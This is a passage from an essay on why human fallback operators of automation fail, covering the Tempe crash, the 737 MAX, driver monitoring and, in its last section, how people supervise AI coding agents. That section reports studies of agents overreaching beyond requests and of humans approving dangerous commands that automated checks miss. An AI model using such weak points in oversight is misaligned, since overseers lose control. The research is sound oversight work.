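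Operators also have duties, even when their control is limited. Vasquez had accepted a job that consisted largely of watching the road, and she knew that Uber prohibited phones. If working with automation excused every lapse, operators would have less reason to stay alert, and other road users would be in more danger. Vasquez and Uber can both be responsible for the same death. Elish's term describes misplaced blame, so it doesn't determine how much blame a particular operator deserves.

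A fairer judgement would consider how the automation had affected the operator. Pilots have no control over whether the manufacturer leaves a system out of their manuals, or whether the aircraft displays a reading. Operators have more control over where they look, although staying attentive becomes harder after months in which nothing happens. On this basis, the Lion Air crew deserve much less blame than Vasquez does. Uber still bears a large share of the responsibility for the Tempe crash, because it chose to rely on one person staying constantly attentive and seldom checked whether she was.

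## What keeps a fallback operator able to act?

A remedy that restores an operator's attention may do nothing for their knowledge, skill or time to act. Attention monitoring, such as a camera that detects a driver looking at a phone, would not have helped the Lion Air crew, who were paying close attention but had never heard of MCAS. Researchers have measured the effects of some remedies fairly well and of others hardly at all.

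### Checking that drivers are watching

Partially automated cars monitor their drivers' attention with a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel, a camera that tracks the eyes or head, or both. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a reminder and then gives stronger warnings. Some cars finally slow down and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

The 14 people in the month-long Autopilot study learned to satisfy these warnings with little effort. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers responded in about three seconds on average and let fewer than 2% of the warnings escalate. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%.

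The warnings worked very well at getting drivers to respond promptly. But as the drivers got used to them, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each warning. They also took their hands off again sooner after the warning stopped. The lockouts didn't deter everyone, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

Better reminders may not be enough to keep drivers attentive. In IIHS's study of 29 Volvo drivers, the last group drove after an update to the attention reminders and was still distracted more than 30% of the time it used the automation. IIHS couldn't tell whether the update had any effect, because it had also started recruiting people who drove a lot on highways.

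It is harder to fool a camera than a steering wheel sensor by nudging the wheel, but how well a camera works depends on what its software counts as attention. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, restarted its timer after even a very brief glance at the road. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, also gives credit for detecting short glances away from the road that add up, such as to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. That rule is better suited to detecting a driver who keeps looking back and forth between the road and a screen.

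Europe has gone furthest in making such checks compulsory. Since July 2026, EU law has required all new cars to warn drivers who look down for too long (about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h). At 120 km/h a car covers 117 metres in that time, so the warning could still come too late for a hazard like the one in Tempe. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to detect a disengaged driver, escalate its warnings and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

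The United States had no equivalent federal standard when the two BlueCruise crashes happened in 2024. IIHS publishes voluntary ratings instead, and that year it gave 11 of 14 systems its lowest rating for their safeguards.

### Colleagues, breaks and fake threats

After the crash, Uber went back to having a second person in the car. This may discourage phone use, but it is less clear that two people catch more of a machine's errors. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other readings contradicted them.

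A second pilot is still valuable for sharing the work and taking over if the other becomes ill. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, at least with current cockpits, airlines could not show that leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise was as safe as having two there.

Breaks reduce the decline in detection during a watch. Mackworth's volunteers largely avoided it when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. EU rules limit airport baggage screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous viewing. This may be stricter than necessary, because detection stayed fairly stable for an hour when Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested professional screeners on a simulated task in 2020. Breaks are unlikely to do much about learned trust, which builds up over weeks.

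Airports also use fake threats to make targets less rare. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and afterwards shows the screener a message that it was a test. If real bombs turn up in one bag in ten million and the software adds a threat to one in 50, the screener sees a threat in about 2% of bags.

Some laboratory evidence supports this. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of searching with common targets and told them after each picture whether they had been right. They then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. They had become more willing to answer "yes", so the method also produces more false alarms.

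Fake threats also give an employer a continuous record of how well each person is watching, which Uber didn't have. But they test screeners only on the kinds of threat in the software's library, and screeners may learn to recognise the images. The method is also hard to transfer to driving, because showing an operator a fake pedestrian on a real road could make them brake in front of real traffic.

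### Disclosing what the software can do

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress changed what manufacturers have to tell the FAA through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule, lists five categories of information the Act requires. One covers any system that can, without a command from the crew, operate something needed to control the aircraft or change its path or speed. Another covers any handling problem that would break the FAA's rules if software didn't correct it. MCAS would probably have fallen into both.

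Manufacturers also have to report later changes that significantly alter what they told the FAA. This requirement would cover Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds.

But Boeing had kept that extension from the FAA's training group, not from its airworthiness staff. In the same law, the U.S. Congress (2020) required the FAA to set up a project team for each new airliner application, including human factors experts and staff from its certification and flight standards branches. The team advises on training as well as design, so a gap like this should be easier to notice. Another provision, in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, requires manufacturers to supply the information needed to train crews on cockpit systems.

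These measures give the FAA more information, but its staff still have to judge how much of it pilots need. The disclosure rule also seems unfinished. The FAA still called it a proposal in a separate 2025 rule, and the agency's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated in September 2026, lists no final version. The FAA has used an interim policy for new applications since November 2023, according to *Stage*, a list of publications from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association.

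### Testing what pilots will do

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The FAA's current guidance on safety assessments, *AC 25.1309-1B*, tells manufacturers to verify such assumptions by checking that the aircraft gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time. If pilots might not respond as expected, the manufacturer should work out the consequences and change the task or the system.

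The guidance relies mainly on the judgement of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists. Complex situations may also need simulator or flight tests. The guidance describes estimating the probability of crew error as "not currently considered feasible". If the specialists judge that pilots will recognise the problem and have time to deal with it, the manufacturer can assume that they will, which in effect sets those pilots' failure rate to zero in the analysis.

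Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew handles it properly. If one crew in ten fails, there will be one crash every ten million hours, which is a hundred times the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 1,000 could fail.

The FAA has a good reason not to demand such numbers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in 1,000 mishandles the fault, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 crews without a single failure. But a much smaller test can expose a bad assumption. If a third of crews mishandle a fault, a test with ten crews has a 98% chance of including at least one that does. The pilots would have to be typical airline pilots, and the simulator would have to reproduce all the alerts the fault triggers.

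In 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods for testing pilots' responses probably already existed. Industry has since done some work in this area. GAMA (2023) identified pilots' response times and the choice of representative pilots as topics needing attention, and GAMA (2024) set out a method for predicting crew errors during design. The FAA's broader proposal to update airliner standards, published in June 2026, mainly concerns cabin interiors and propulsion controls, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*.

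Boeing made the MAX less dependent on a quick response from pilots. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the column. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* reports that the FAA approved these changes and new pilot training in November 2020. The training includes time in a simulator.

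In December 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from a deadline for modern cockpit alerts, but required two further improvements to every MAX. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes them as a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. With a third source, the computers are more likely to identify which of two conflicting sensors is wrong. Airlines have three years to fit both improvements after the FAA approves the MAX 10. When the FAA (2025) published its plan in December 2025, it had not yet approved the MAX 10.

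### Practising by hand and with failures

Airlines can preserve pilots' skills by having them fly by hand, in a simulator or on suitable flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), draft guidance that the agency finalized later that year, recommends procedures and training for manual flying, managing automation and monitoring. Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* reports that the FAA was responding to persistent weaknesses in how crews managed automation. The guidance is advisory, so it sets no compulsory number of hours.

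Since 2019, US airline pilots have had to train in recovering from a full stall and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed, among other exercises. This addresses a gap in training that Air France 447 exposed. The FAA (2014) had proposed that stall training include realistic cases at high altitude with the autopilot on. It also advised instructors to consider the circumstances when judging how much height a pilot lost, because a strict limit can teach pilots to keep the nose up, which is dangerous in a stall.

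The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had trouble with navigation and fault-finding, and routine hand-flying probably won't preserve those skills. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps following the computer's guidance gets little practice at either. Airlines should therefore sometimes have pilots fly without the map and the flight director as well, preferably in a simulator.

Occasionally returning an automated task to people may also help them monitor it better. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had an automated routine watch simulated engines, then gave the job back to some participants for 10 minutes. Those participants later caught more of the automation's failures than those who had never taken over. The experiment doesn't show how often a professional would need to take over, or how long the benefit would last.

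Another approach is to let people see the automation fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had experienced such failures checked a computer's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that the system could fail, although even they didn't check everything they should have.

### Earlier warnings and gradual handovers

Operators have more time to act if the automation shows that it is nearing its limits. On China Airlines 006, a display showing how much of its available control the autopilot was using could have alerted the captain while the wings were still level. The FAA now advises that an urgent warning should come while both the aircraft and the crew can still prevent a catastrophe.

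Such displays can help drivers, but may also make them less attentive. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Tove Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers an estimate of how well the car could keep driving itself. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the display is accurate, but it would not have been in Tempe, where the software recognised the emergency too late to stop.

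A car can also hand over steering gradually. With shared steering, the car and the driver both apply force to the wheel, and the driver can overrule the car by pushing harder. Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie found in 2005 that shared steering reduced drivers' steering errors by at least 30% and let them spend less time looking at the road. It could also help a driver in the first half-minute or so after a takeover, when their steering is still unsettled. The 2005 experiment did not test takeovers, though, and if the car is steering towards the hazard, the driver needs full control at once, not a gradual handover.

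### Stopping, and why aircraft can't

The most reliable way to give fallback operators more time is to design the automation to depend on them less. A car can often stop by itself, as UN Regulation 157 requires when the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, and the driver can then take minutes to work out what is wrong.

An airliner can stop safely only by landing, which may take hours if it is over an ocean and requires many of the systems that might have failed. The nearest equivalent to a safe stop in the air is stable flight that the aircraft can maintain while the crew thinks. Air France 447 was in roughly stable flight when its autopilot disconnected, but no system kept it there.

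An automatic manoeuvre can save an aircraft when the pilot has run out of time. The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system works partly because the correct response is nearly always the same. Boeing's MCAS also pushed the aircraft in one direction, but a faulty sensor reading triggered it when that direction was wrong.

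A car's attempt to reach a "safe state", such as stopping at the roadside, can also cause harm if its system misidentifies what is around it. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

### More equipment that can fail

Most of these remedies add sensors and software, which can fail or mislead people as the original automation did. In the IIHS study, about half of the Autopilot warnings came even though the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. BlueCruise made the opposite mistake in San Antonio and classified a distracted driver as attentive. A driver who relies on warnings to know when to look up will be in more danger when the car fails to give one.

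Deciding whether to let pilots silence an alarm can be hard. The planned switch for silencing stall warnings on the 737 MAX would have spared the Lion Air crew several minutes of a false alarm. But pilots who have lost their airspeed readings often doubt their stall warnings, and on a flight like Air France 447 they might silence a correct warning that they needed to act on.

Anything meant to keep a fallback operator able to act, such as an alert, is worth assessing as a safety device in its own right. The FAA asks aircraft manufacturers to assess alerts this way. They have to treat the loss of an alert as a failure and assess false alerts too. If missing a fault would be catastrophic, the fault and the loss of its alert must be extremely unlikely to occur together. The same reasoning suggests giving a warning its own sensor where possible.

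The objection is much weaker against remedies that add little or no automation, such as breaks, manual practice and telling pilots what a system does. It is also weaker when the new device works without changing what people do. Automatic braking that drivers never notice until it prevents a crash gives them little reason to look away. But some of the benefit may disappear once they know they can count on it.

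### Removing the human fallback

If keeping people ready is so hard, it may be better not to rely on them. A developer would then have to show that the machine meets the safety target without a human operator, with automatic backups for its failures. This would prevent a company from using an unreliable operator to justify a weaker machine, as Uber did. It would also spare operators a job that few people can do well for months.

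The best evidence for this approach comes from driverless taxis. In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo ran the study itself and chose where its cars operated, but a result this large is hard to explain by favourable conditions alone.

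Waymo's cars still request help from remote staff in some situations, although they don't rely on staff to brake for a pedestrian. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across part of San Francisco. So many cars requested confirmation at once that staff could not keep up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited in the road. The power cut caused problems for the cars and overloaded their human backup at the same time, but the cars could at least stop while they waited.

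Removing pilots from airliners would be much harder. In the earlier example, a fault occurs once in a million flight hours and is catastrophic if nobody handles it. Without a pilot, an automatic backup would have to handle it at least 999 times in 1,000, and whatever caused the fault must not also disable the backup. Engineers may be able to achieve this for a fault they know about, but they would have to do it for every dangerous fault, including those that pilots now handle so routinely that nobody records them.

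The case for removing the human is strongest when there are only a few seconds to act and the machine can stop or make a simple correction that is almost always right. A person is more useful when there are minutes to think and the designers may not have foreseen the failure. Many systems have both kinds of failure. A company can give the fast ones to an automatic safeguard and the slow ones to a trained person, as long as it does not also rely on that person for the fast ones.

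## Do people who supervise AI systems face the same problem?

Many programmers now supervise coding agents, AI systems that write code and take actions on a computer, such as running commands or deleting files. In one way this is easier than backing up an autopilot, because a company can hold new code until someone has read it. But faulty code sets off no alarm and can look as good as correct code. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models also supply fluent explanations with their advice, which make it seem more credible than older automated advice.

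### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent can run a command that deletes data or exposes a password, and reviewing the finished code won't undo the damage. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they act. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how common this is.

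Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, supervise it differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

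Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent but have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be partly right, but users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of this shows how many harmful actions users let through.

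Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test what people miss, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

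This fall looks like a vigilance decrement, although the testers who reached the later requests may simply have been those who clicked through quickly. The low starting point is more striking, because Mackworth's volunteers caught most signals even late in their watch, while these testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers at work may do better. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

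The counts also suggest how useful a person would be as a backup to the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, or about 5%. They refused almost 15% of the commands it blocked (both rates are calculated from Anthropic's counts). The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people too. The testers might have been more careful if they had been reviewing only what the check had missed. But Claude Code does hand some difficult cases back to its users, because it returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

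Part of the problem is that permission requests show users a command but not its effects, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes. If users approve a request to run a script, they approve whatever code is inside it. They also see so many requests that some switch on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust.

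Letting people set rules in advance reduces the number of approval requests, but it may not make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

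The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. From these counts, they stopped about 40% of the overreach, and the people who approved each action stopped about 60%. Both rates are far better than 13.6%, but people should have refused more than a third of the actions in this test. Dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use, and people miss more of them because they are rare.

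### Following wrong advice

People also supervise AI when they decide whether to follow its advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Refusing an AI's permission request can also take more effort than approving it, since approval takes a keystroke and refusal may mean finding another way to do the job.

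But people can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how people at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft with AI help. Wrong advice misled 9.0% of one group and 3.9% of the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

Experts may be harder to mislead when a task resembles their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In seven of the 13, experts did such a task, and the evidence of bias was weak or absent. Several of the others used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. But a lack of incentive can't be the whole explanation, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its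 title even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

Programmers are experts doing their own work, so they may judge an agent's code better than most of these experiments suggest. They may be less careful when approving its commands, because approvals interrupt the task they care about, and in studies of complacency, people neglect monitoring most when other tasks compete for their attention.

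### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Holding code for review gives people enough time only if they can keep up with the volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been before the target, and the median change had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

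| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures imply that about four times as many changes as before went through without a written comment from a reviewer, and about nine times as many had no human review.

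Reviewers don't seem to have taken AI-written code less seriously. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. This suggests reviewers were overloaded more than complacent. The company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline was deliberate. The company set the pace of the work, whereas in a crash physics limits the time available to act.

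Other data suggest that thin review is common, though not always because of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the accepted changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

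At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reverted (undid) earlier ones stayed roughly flat. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that review was working as well as before:

- Someone has to notice a fault before they can revert it, and a security hole or code that is hard to maintain may go unnoticed for a long time.
- Developers can fix a fault without reverting the original change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than output as a whole, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones.
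- AI reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. In that case the software stayed sound, but not because of human review.

The last possibility would be good news, as long as the AI reviewers don't tend to miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

### Understanding code that someone else wrote

More time won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not reliably faster on the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a supervisor most needs. The group without AI ran into more errors during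 the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which was probably good practice.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

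The experiment shows that someone can finish a task with AI and learn less about it than if they had done it by hand. It doesn't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, the question the Polish colonoscopy study raised about doctors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that randomised experiments in this area are mostly small and mostly involve people who are still learning. But experienced programmers also have to learn new libraries, and a company's code becomes unfamiliar to its staff if agents write most of it.

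### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

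Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much. Awareness alone may not help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. This may only mean that heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but knowing about the risk didn't make them careful.

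These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 wouldn't govern its permission requests.

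### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use technology, argued in 2022 that rules like these wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't. He thought such policies could make matters worse, because a human overseer makes a flawed system seem acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

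One reply is that people do badly when the review process is poorly designed, and that better designs improve the results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make an answer easy to check. But in a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that wants satisfied users may avoid them.

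Coding agents provide some support for this reply. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They probably rejected many of the plans because of preference rather than safety, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan is easier to understand than a command and has more to do with what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, so that people can save their attention for the ones that can't.

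These studies are compatible with Green's argument, since he asked for evidence that oversight works and they show how to collect it. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum success rate. A company could measure its own rate by planting known faults in code or permission requests, much as airports add fake threats to X-ray images. A fake permission request is harmless as long as approving it doesn't run anything.
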